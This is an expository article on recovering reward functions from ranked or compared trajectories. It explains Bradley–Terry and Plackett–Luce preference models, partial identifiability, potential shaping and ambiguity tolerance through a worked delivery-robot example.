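# Identifying a reward function from ranked trajectories, and the role of priors

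## What does it mean to recover a reward from ranked trajectories?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an objective from what people do or judge to be good, so that nobody has to write the objective down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define a good scramble in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. An algorithm can collect many such choices and search for a numerical reward that accounts for them. However, several different rewards usually account for the same choices, and an agent that maximises the wrong one may do things nobody wanted.

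### The setting, and a delivery robot

The usual model is the Markov decision process. An agent moves through the world in steps: at each step it is in some state, takes an action, and lands in a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function $R$ gives each such transition a number. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a part of one. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way,

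$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below one makes later rewards count for less (with $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has an expected return that no other policy exceeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. Reward learning has to find the reward first.

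Take a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Suppose that three features of a trajectory matter: parcels delivered, minutes taken and metres of wet floor crossed. Write $\varphi$ for the list of those three counts and $w$ for a list of weights, so that the return is

$$w \cdot \varphi = w_{\text{parcel}} \times \text{parcels} + w_{\text{time}} \times \text{minutes} + w_{\text{wet}} \times \text{metres}.$$

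The weights are the task parameter here, and they pick one reward function out of a known family. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same weighted form to model moral values. They give each value its own reward component and treat a person's value system as the weights on those components.

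Trajectory A delivers one parcel in four minutes and keeps to dry floor, so $\varphi(A) = (1, 4, 0)$. Trajectory B delivers one parcel in two minutes by cutting across three metres of wet floor, so $\varphi(B) = (1, 2, 3)$. A person watches both and prefers A. If that person ranks by return and makes no mistakes, then

$$w_{\text{parcel}} + 4w_{\text{time}} > w_{\text{parcel}} + 2w_{\text{time}} + 3w_{\text{wet}}, \quad \text{which reduces to} \quad 2w_{\text{time}} > 3w_{\text{wet}}.$$

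The parcel weight cancels, leaving one inequality between the other two weights. If delay is penalised, the inequality means that a metre of wet floor is penalised more than 40 seconds of delay. The sensible-looking weights $(10, -1, -1)$ satisfy it, but so do $(0, 1, 0)$, which reward the robot for delay, and $(-10, -1, -1)$, under which each delivery loses ten points and the robot does best by delivering nothing.

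### Where the problem comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older way to recover a reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Econometricians worked for decades on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard modern versions of the two are the same probabilistic model. Ng and Russell already saw it as a key issue that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal, an ambiguity they called degeneracy.

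Preference-based reinforcement learning, which emerged in the early 2010s, learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which combines demonstrations with comparisons by learning a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Agents trained on this reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

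Brown and colleagues also use a reward of zero everywhere to illustrate what a ranking adds. Every behaviour is optimal under this reward, so no set of demonstrations can rule it out, but a single pair in which one trajectory is ranked strictly better can.

### From answers to a fitted reward

In the simplest format, a person sees two trajectories and picks one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes strict preference from indifference and from incomparability, where no preference relation holds. It also notes that experts' answers can contradict each other because experts err. Christiano and colleagues allowed for all of this. Their raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. A tie counted half for each clip, and the algorithm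 discarded the pairs that raters could not compare.

Contradictory answers break the tidy inequality above, so most methods assume a preference model in which better trajectories win more often but not always. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

The probability that the person chooses one trajectory over another depends only on the difference in their returns. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely to be chosen, while the one with the higher return has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other. With the sensible weights $(10, -1, -1)$, A has a return of 6 and B a return of 5, so the person should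 choose A about 73% of the time.

The size of the gap can also be inferred from how often the person chooses each option. If a person compared A with B many times and chose A in 73% of the comparisons, the gap would have to be about 1, and the inequality would become an equation, $2w_{\text{time}} - 3w_{\text{wet}} \approx 1$. Error frequencies thus give the relative sizes of gaps (cardinal information), while a flawless judge's choices give only the order (ordinal information). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) reach the odd conclusion that noisy comparisons can determine a reward more precisely than noiseless ones, but they add that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real raters need not follow the formula, and Christiano and colleagues themselves modified it to include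 a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

People can also rank several trajectories at once. Add trajectory C, a slow dry route with $\varphi(C) = (1, 6, 0)$, and suppose that the person ranks A above B above C. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, describe it as repeatedly choosing the best remaining item:

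$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{G(\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{G(\tau_j)}}.$$

For the robot, that is the probability that A ranks first among all three, times the probability that B then beats C. With weights $(10, -1, -1)$, this probability is $0.67 \times 0.73$, or about 49%. When $K = 2$, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

A common shortcut is to break a ranking of $K$ items into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that when Plackett–Luce holds and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, both methods converge, and that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with less variance when data are plentiful. The practical gain looks modest so far. Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model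 rank camera images from three simulated robot-arm tasks. In each task, the full-ranking fit matched or beat the other methods for at least one of the three ranking sizes tested, but testing three sizes gave it three chances to do so.

Whichever format the answers take, the fit is usually by maximum likelihood: choose the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. For pairs, this means minimising

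$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between feature lists. T-REX and the system of Christiano and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a neural network and keep essentially the same loss.

If the fit is given only the answer "A over B", the loss keeps falling as $2w_{\text{time}} - 3w_{\text{wet}}$ grows, so no finite set of weights is best. Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, while Christiano and colleagues penalise large parameters. With a penalty on large weights, the fit for the robot settles on finite numbers, with $w_{\text{parcel}}$ at exactly zero. Since the answer gives no information about parcels, that zero comes entirely from the penalty, which here acts as a prior, a weighting of candidate rewards set before anyone sees the rankings.

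### Identifiable, partially identifiable, feasible

A fitting procedure returns one reward function even when the data don't determine a single one. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of changes. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of candidates.

Skalse and colleagues make this exact by treating a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. For trajectory comparisons under Bradley–Terry, $f(R)$ is the table of choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the same idea, first characterising the class of rewards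 that lead to the same answers and then examining which guarantees hold despite the ambiguity.

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the data and the preference model. If the judge makes no errors, each answer gives an inequality, and the feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build feasible sets for demonstrations this way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by intersecting linear constraints, so new data can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Under Bradley–Terry, however, every answer has nonzero probability under every reward, so a finite data set excludes none of them. Zhu and colleagues instead use a region around the best fit that contains the true weights with high probability.

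### Three sources of ambiguity

Different rewards can give the same choice probabilities for every possible comparison. If a robot gets five extra points for the first step of each run, whatever it does in that step, every return rises by five. The differences between returns stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. This is a simple case of potential shaping, which adds to each transition's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. More data cannot distinguish between such rewards, so researchers normally pick one by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, shift their learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

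Zhu and colleagues adopt the convention that the weights sum to zero. This is harmless when each option has its own weight and only differences between options matter. For the delivery robot, it would be a substantive claim, because it would set the value of a parcel equal to the penalty for one minute plus the penalty for one metre of wet floor.

Which rewards are indistinguishable also depends on which comparisons are allowed. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the two clips in a pair had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step did not change the difference between their total rewards. It would have changed that difference if the clips had been of unequal length.

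Ambiguity can also remain because the person has given too few answers. The preference for A over B means that the penalty for a metre of wet floor is greater than that for 40 seconds of delay. Ranking B above C adds $3w_{\text{wet}} > 4w_{\text{time}}$, which means it is less than the penalty for 80 seconds. Together the two inequalities force $w_{\text{time}}$ to be negative, which rules out the weights that rewarded delay. Further comparisons of dry detours with wet short cuts would narrow this range. Progress is slower when answers are noisy. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove, the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many.

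By contrast, no number of further answers about A, B and C would constrain the parcel weight $w_{\text{parcel}}$, because each delivers exactly one parcel. The problem is the comparison distribution, meaning how often the person is shown each pair. Here, the person is never shown a pair with different numbers of parcels.

The error bound of Zhu and colleagues has this limitation. It measures error in the weights only along the feature differences that the comparisons contain. If every trajectory delivers one parcel, a parcel weight that is wrong by 100 adds nothing to the measured error. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by analyzing the loss. It proves that a reward which fits almost as well as the true one must have an error in return that varies little across the sampled trajectories. An error that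 is the same for every sampled trajectory meets this condition and does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. The wrong parcel weight produces such an error.

We also can't detect this problem from the quality of the fit. The weights $(10, -1, -1)$ and $(-10, -1, -1)$ both predict a 73% chance of choosing A over B and a 49% chance of the full ranking, although a robot with the first weights delivers parcels and one with the second avoids them. A single question of another kind would distinguish them. Let trajectory D be a run that ends at once in the depot, with $\varphi(D) = (0, 0, 0)$. If a flawless judge prefers A to D, then $w_{\text{parcel}} + 4w_{\text{time}} > 0$, so a parcel is worth more than four minutes of the robot's time.

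## Which reward functions produce the same rankings even with unlimited data?

Even if the person judging the delivery robot could compare every possible pair of trajectories any number of times, their answers would fit either no reward function or infinitely many. Which reward functions fit depends on what the person compares and how they make mistakes.

### Whether any reward fits

We can turn any complete ranking of finitely many trajectories into numbers by giving the worst trajectory 0, the next one 1, and so on. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) call such a scoring a utility, which is compatible with the ranking if it preserves the order, including ties. A utility can score each trajectory as a whole, but a reward function has to produce the score by adding up numbers assigned to single transitions,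 and many rankings don't allow that. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes the same point using axioms. The standard von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for rational choice between gambles permit every ordering of trajectories, so a theory of rewards on transitions needs an extra axiom.

Some rankings fit no reward function. For example, a robot goes out to an office by the north or south corridor and comes back by either, and a person wants it to return the way it came. The person therefore prefers north–north to south–north, and south–south to north–south. Both trajectories in the first pair earn the same reward for returning by the north corridor, so going out by the north must earn more than going out by the south. The second pair requires the opposite by the same reasoning, so no reward fits both preferences. The contradiction disappears if the state records which corridor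 the robot used on the way out, because returning north after going out north is then a different transition from returning north after going out south. Whether a reward fits the ranking therefore depends partly on what the designer put into the state.

Drago and colleagues give a way to test for this. They choose the utility $u$ and the reward $r$ together so as to minimise

$$\eta = \sum_\tau \big(u(\tau) - G_r(\tau)\big)^2,$$

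where $u$ must respect the ranking, run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, and leave a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between neighbours. If a reward fits the ranking and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the minimum $\eta^*$ is zero. If none fits, the minimum is positive, and an agent that plans with the approximate reward loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta^*}$ in expected utility. For the corridor example, with the full ranking north–north, south–south, north–south, south–north, the minimum works out at $(1+\varepsilon)^2/4$. The guarantee is then a loss of at most $1 + \varepsilon$, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is useful for rankings that a reward almost fits.

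People also sometimes find two trajectories incomparable. Scoring each trajectory with a single number can't express this, because two numbers are always either equal or one is larger. Drago and colleagues instead use several utilities and rank one trajectory above another only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Finding the smallest number of utilities needed is NP-hard. The results below assume that a single true reward produces the person's choices.

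### Sorting rewards by the data they would generate

Skalse and colleagues use the function $f$ from the previous section, which takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. They sort all reward functions into groups, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same group exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and call this division the invariance partition of $f$. If one reward function fits the data, the others that fit are exactly those in its group.

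One data source is then less ambiguous than another if its partition splits the other's groups into smaller ones. Similarly, the ambiguity doesn't affect a particular use of the reward if all rewards within each group give the same output. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this condition as the data containing enough information to compute that output.

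Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that keep a reward function inside it. The simplest is a mask, which alters the reward arbitrarily on some set of transitions. If the robot can never get into the locked archive, no trajectory passes through it, so the reward there can take any value. Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by some $c > 0$. Potential shaping, which appeared in a simple form in the previous section, is less obvious.

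### Why potential shaping cancels

Let $\Phi$ give each state a number, its potential, and define a new reward

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a segment of $n$ steps, the extra terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots$$

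Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step takes away. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero on an infinite trajectory with $\gamma < 1$, and it is zero at the end of one that ends in a terminal state because the definition requires terminal states to have zero potential. In both cases $G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the return shifts by an amount that depends only on the initial state.

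Suppose a robot's environment has three states: a depot, a corridor and an office. Every run starts at the depot and ends at the office, and the robot can go through the corridor or take a lift straight to the office. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, with potentials of 4 for the depot, 12 for the corridor and 0 for the office.

| Transition | Original reward $R$ | Shaped reward $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | −1 | $-1 + 0.5 \times 12 - 4 = 1$ |
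| Corridor to office | 8 | $8 + 0 - 12 = -4$ |
| Depot to office by lift | 2 | $2 + 0 - 4 = -2$ |

Under $R$, the corridor route has a return of $-1 + 0.5 \times 8 = 3$ and the lift has a return of 2. Under $R'$, the corridor route has a return of $1 + 0.5 \times (-4) = -1$ and the lift has a return of $-2$. Both returns fall by 4, the potential of the depot, so the gap between them is still 1. A Bradley–Terry judge therefore picks the corridor route 73% of the time under either reward, even though one reward is positive for arriving at the office and the other is negative.

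When complete trajectories are compared under Bradley–Terry, potential shaping is the only change to the reward function, apart from masks, that leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. To prove this, suppose that the returns under $R$ and $R'$ differ by the same constant $k$ on every trajectory from a start state. Let $s$ be a state reachable by some fixed path of $n$ steps. For any continuation $\xi$ from $s$, the total return is the return of the path plus $\gamma^n G(\xi)$. The total differs by $k$ and the path's return differs by a fixed amount, so $G(\xi) - G'(\xi)$ must be the same for every continuation from $s$. Let $\Phi(s)$ be that difference. Splitting a continuation into its first transition and the rest then gives $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is potential shaping.

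### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues prove six such results. In the table, "shaping" means $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, "scaling" means $R' = cR$ with $c > 0$, and a segment may have any length, including zero.

| Data, without limit | Changes that leave the data the same | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at every start state; any change on unreachable transitions | 3.7 |
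| Bradley–Terry choices between segments | Any change on impossible transitions | 3.8 |
| Bradley–Terry choices between whole trajectories | Shaping with $\Phi = k$ at every start state; any change on unreachable transitions | 3.9 |
| Error-free choices between segments | Scaling and any change on impossible transitions; in some environments, other changes that preserve the order and the zeros of single-step rewards | 3.10 |
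| Error-free choices between whole trajectories | At least shaping with $\Phi = k$ at every start state, scaling, and any change on unreachable transitions | 3.11 |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly shaping with $\Phi = k$ at every start state, scaling, and any change on unreachable transitions | 3.12 |

The fifth row is only a lower bound. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments the set of indistinguishable reward functions is larger than the row lists, and they don't have an exact description of that set.

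The constant $k$ can be detected from exact returns but not from choices, which give information only about differences between returns. For example, someone who knows that the corridor route is worth 3 can rule out the shaped reward, which makes it worth −1. The potential has to be the same at all start states because the person may compare a run from the depot with a run from the loading bay. If the potentials at those two states differed, shaping would change the difference in return between the runs.

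People often compare only trajectories with a common start. A rater of language-model outputs, for example, typically sees two answers to one prompt, which is the start state. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves these rankings unchanged, so the rewards of answers to different prompts can't be meaningfully compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns for a similar reason against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed set of items are determined up to one constant if chains of comparisons connect all the items. If a data set compares poems only with poems, it doesn't determine the level of their rewards relative to everything else.

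Error-free comparisons narrow down the reward function even less. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two people who agree on the better answer to each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. If one model does better on the first prompt and another does better on the second, the two people want different models. Their comparisons within each prompt are identical, so any method that learns from those comparisons alone must choose the same model for both people, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

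### Segments settle what whole trajectories cannot

Shaping can't be detected from rankings of whole trajectories because the final potential drops out. In a segment that stops midway, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ remains. Suppose a person compares two one-step segments, depot to corridor and corridor to office. Under the original reward these are worth −1 and 8, so the person prefers the second. Shaping changes the values to 1 and −4, which reverses the preference.

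If segments of every length are allowed, Bradley–Terry choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single transition $x$ with an empty segment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. Write $\beta$ for how sharply the person discriminates, so that choices depend on $\beta$ times the gap in return (the formula in the previous section had $\beta = 1$). Then

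$$P(x \succ \text{nothing}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta R(x)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1 - P}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a person with the original reward would prefer taking the step into the corridor to taking no step 27% of the time, and a person with the shaped reward would do so 73% of the time.

The theorem is hard to use because it relies on the empty segment to fix the zero point, and it is unclear how a rater should judge a clip in which nothing happens. Clips of equal length avoid this problem but leave a constant shift in the reward undetermined (see the previous section). Skalse and colleagues leave open how limits on length affect the ambiguity.

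The missing constant can matter in practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that fit a reward by assuming that people compare segments by summed reward. Such comparisons fail to identify a constant shift, among other things, so the experimenters added 50 segment pairs with synthetic labels to each data set. With these pairs, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every data set and at every training sample size.

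### What errors reveal

The robot's routes A, B and C show why, in the table, noisy choices leave less ambiguity than error-free ones. An error-free judge's ranking showed only that the penalty for a metre of wet floor was between 40 and 80 seconds of delay, and asking the same questions a million more times would give the same range.

Now let the judge follow Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$ and choose A over B, and B over C, 73% of the time each. Both inequalities then become equations:

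$$2w_{\text{time}} - 3w_{\text{wet}} = 1, \qquad -4w_{\text{time}} + 3w_{\text{wet}} = 1.$$

The solution is $w_{\text{time}} = w_{\text{wet}} = -1$, so a metre of wet floor reduces the reward exactly as much as 60 seconds do. A flawless judge always picks the better route, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 100, so the answers don't show how large the gap is.

All of this extra information comes from the assumed formula. Under Bradley–Terry, a choice rate of 99.75% implies a gap six times as large as a rate of 73.1% does. If the judge's errors followed a normal distribution instead, the gap would be about 4.6 times as large. Data could in principle distinguish the two formulas, because gaps must add up. If A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, while normal errors predict 89.1%. Detecting a difference that small would take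 thousands of answers from a person whose habits stayed the same. Cardinal information obtained this way therefore depends heavily on an assumption that few data sets could test.

Error-free rankings can sometimes reveal the ratios between rewards, because a return is a sum of rewards. For example, suppose a single state has two actions that earn 1 and 1.5, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Doing the second action once is then as good as doing the first one twice, since $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Any reward function that preserves this tie must keep the ratio between the two actions' rewards, so only its scale is undetermined. This is the most favourable case in the fourth row of the table. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves a similar result for a different preference model, in which people add to a segment's rewards a value for the state where it stops. In that model, the order of all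 segments determines the reward up to a positive scale and a constant.

Rankings determine the least about rewards when rewards never add together. If every run consists of one action and then stops, actions worth 1 and 10 produce the same ranking as actions worth 9 and 10. The difference matters when an agent has to take risks, and a person can reveal it by comparing lotteries. If stopping at once is worth 0, someone who values the actions at 1 and 10 is indifferent between the lesser action for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of the better action and a 90% chance of stopping at once. If the actions are worth 9 and 10, the chance of the better action has to be 90%. A complete set of such choices determines utilities up to a positive scale and a constant, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Skalse and colleagues translate the constant into potential shaping, which gives the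 last row of the table.

### When the noise level is unknown

The calculation for the wet floor assumed that $\beta = 1$. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap, and

$$\beta\,\big(G(A) - G(B)\big) = \frac{\beta}{c}\,\big(c\,G(A) - c\,G(B)\big)$$

for any $c > 0$. Weights of $(10, -1, -1)$ with $\beta = 1$ therefore predict exactly the same choices as weights of $(20, -2, -2)$ with $\beta = 0.5$. A careful judge with mild preferences looks like a careless one with strong preferences. If $\beta$ is unknown, the overall scale is lost, although the ratios between gaps survive and the metre of wet floor still costs 60 seconds.

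A more flexible noise model leaves less of the reward identifiable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a separate trust parameter, which may be negative for an expert who tends to pick the worse option. This makes even the reward's sign ambiguous, because negating the reward and all the trust parameters together leaves every choice probability unchanged. The method settles the sign by starting with equal trust in all experts, so that a reliable majority moves the reward towards the correct sign. This acts as a prior that most experts are honest and competent, and if most were not, it would favour the reversed reward.

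*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) goes further and lets the noise vary from one pair to the next, on the grounds that people attend to some comparisons more closely than others. It writes the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ as

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the reward of each option, $\beta_{ij}$ the attention paid to the pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ a default leaning towards one of the two. If the defaults are zero but attention is free, any gap of the right sign fits, because $\beta_{ij}$ can stretch or shrink it to match. The noisy choices are then back to being ordinal. If the defaults are free as well, every reward fits: pick any $v$, and set $\eta_{ij}$ to whatever is left over. No number of further choices can help, and a prior over rewards would be deciding the matter on its own.

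### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

Many applications assume that the return is $w \cdot \varphi(\tau)$, a weighted sum of known features, as in the delivery robot. The condition for recovering the weights is then a matter of linear algebra. Let the person compare pairs $(\tau_i, \tau_i')$, and write $d_i = \varphi(\tau_i) - \varphi(\tau_i')$ for the feature difference in pair $i$. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, each choice probability gives one linear equation:

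$$w \cdot d_i = \log\frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}.$$

Two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ predict the same choices exactly when $(w - w') \cdot d_i = 0$ for every pair, and then no amount of data can distinguish them. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when the feature differences $d_i$ span the whole feature space. If $\beta$ is unknown, the same condition identifies the direction of $w$ but not its length.

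For the robot, A minus B is $(0, 2, -3)$ and B minus C is $(0, -4, 3)$. These differences span the time and wet-floor directions, so two choice rates were enough to determine those two weights. Comparing A with the depot run D adds the parcel direction, since A minus D is $(1, 4, 0)$. If the person chooses A over D 99.75% of the time, the reward gap is 6, so $w_{\text{parcel}} + 4w_{\text{time}} = 6$, which gives the last weight, $w_{\text{parcel}} = 10$. In general, $n$ trajectories have at most $n - 1$ independent differences, so three weights need at least four trajectories. Even a far larger set can leave a direction uncovered if the trajectories are poorly chosen.

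When the judge makes no errors, trajectory differences that span the features are not enough to identify the reward function. The differences between A, B and C span time and wet floor, but that judge's ranking was still consistent with a range of penalties per metre of wet floor.

The condition also shows up in the loss that the fitting procedure minimises. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss along a direction $v$ is

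$$\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)(v \cdot d_i)^2,$$

which is zero exactly when no comparison varies along $v$. In that direction the loss is flat. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use curvature in the same way to tell which weights are identifiable from demonstrations.

Instead of depending on a few features, the reward can have a separate value for every state–action pair at every stage of a run. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study this case for runs of $H$ stages with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each trajectory contains exactly one state–action pair per stage, so adding a constant to all the rewards of a stage changes every return by the same amount. The differences between trajectories therefore span $H$ fewer dimensions than there are rewards. After fixing those $H$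 constants by convention, Drago and colleagues need $H(SA - 1)$ comparisons if the exact choice probability is known for each. With two states, two actions and one stage, that is three comparisons.

Potential shaping can change the rankings in Drago and colleagues' setup because the experimenter can put any state–action pair into any stage of a trajectory, even if the robot couldn't get there from the previous stage. Shaping terms cancel only when each step starts where the last one ended. A real robot can't jump between rooms, so there are fewer trajectories to compare, and potential shaping doesn't change any of those comparisons.

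Using only three features rules out shaping for another reason. Comparisons among A, B, C and D determine the weights uniquely, so no shaped version of the robot's reward can be a weighted sum of parcels, minutes and wet metres. This uniqueness depends on the choice of features. If the person also minds the robot's noise, no weighted sum of these three features is the true reward, but the fit will still give one set of weights with high confidence.

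### What ordered ratings add

Instead of comparing trajectories, people can sort them into ordered classes such as bad, neutral and good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduce a method for this called R4. It repeatedly draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class. The feasible set contains every reward that respects the classes:

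$$c(\tau_i) < c(\tau_j) \;\Rightarrow\; G(\tau_i) < G(\tau_j),$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the class that the person gave. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards minimising their loss are exactly this set, provided that the ratings are free of noise and the true reward is among the candidates. The method neither throws out a reward that fits nor keeps one that doesn't.

Ratings give more constraints per judgement than comparisons do. A hundred ratings spread evenly over four classes imply an order for 3,750 pairs of trajectories, while a hundred comparisons order only a hundred pairs. But these constraints are the same kind that a flawless judge provides, so they still leave scaling and potential shaping undetermined. Kharyal and colleagues recommend ratings partly because a person can say that two trajectories are both bad, which they can't say with a comparison. Their loss doesn't use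 this information, so if all the trajectories are in the class "bad", every reward satisfies the condition.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, gives the classes absolute positions. It sets class boundaries on a scale of returns from 0 to 1 and pulls each trajectory's predicted return towards the middle of its class. With three equal classes, the predicted returns of all good trajectories are pulled towards 5/6. This adds cardinal information that the person never gave. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the true reward can fail to minimise the method's loss.

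They also compared the two methods on ratings from eight people, each of whom rated 100 segments in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster and reached higher returns in both tasks, as measured by each task's built-in reward. The participants used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to segments with nearly the same built-in return. Either the participants made errors, which the theorem assumes do not occur, or they judged by something other than the built-in reward.

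## When does the remaining ambiguity change what an agent should do?

The original and shaped rewards for the robot's trip from depot to office fit the same comparisons of whole trips, and the corridor is the better route under both. A designer who only wants the best route therefore doesn't need to know which reward is the true one. The difference would matter if the designer wanted to know whether the trip justifies using one point's worth of electricity, because the trip's return is 3 under the original reward and −1 under the shaped one.

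Skalse and colleagues call this property ambiguity tolerance. As before, let $f$ return the data that a reward would generate. Let $g$ return whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. Then $g$ tolerates the ambiguity of $f$ if, for all rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same answer. When an agent is choosing actions, whether the ambiguity is harmless depends on the environment and the discount factor as well as the reward.

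### Shaping and scaling in a fixed environment

Write $Q(s, a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does and however its luck turns out, so

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s).$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount, as the two routes from the depot did, so the best action stays the best. Multiplying the reward by $c > 0$ multiplies every $Q(s, a)$ by $c$, which doesn't change the best action either.

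Shaping and scaling also preserve the ranking of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the only other kind of change that does so is $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Far more changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy than preserve the whole order. If the lift were worth −100 instead of 2, the corridor would still be the best route. But suppose there are also stairs worth 0, and training stops before the robot has learned to use the corridor. The robot would then choose the stairs over the lift, even though the lift is better under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order because practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy.

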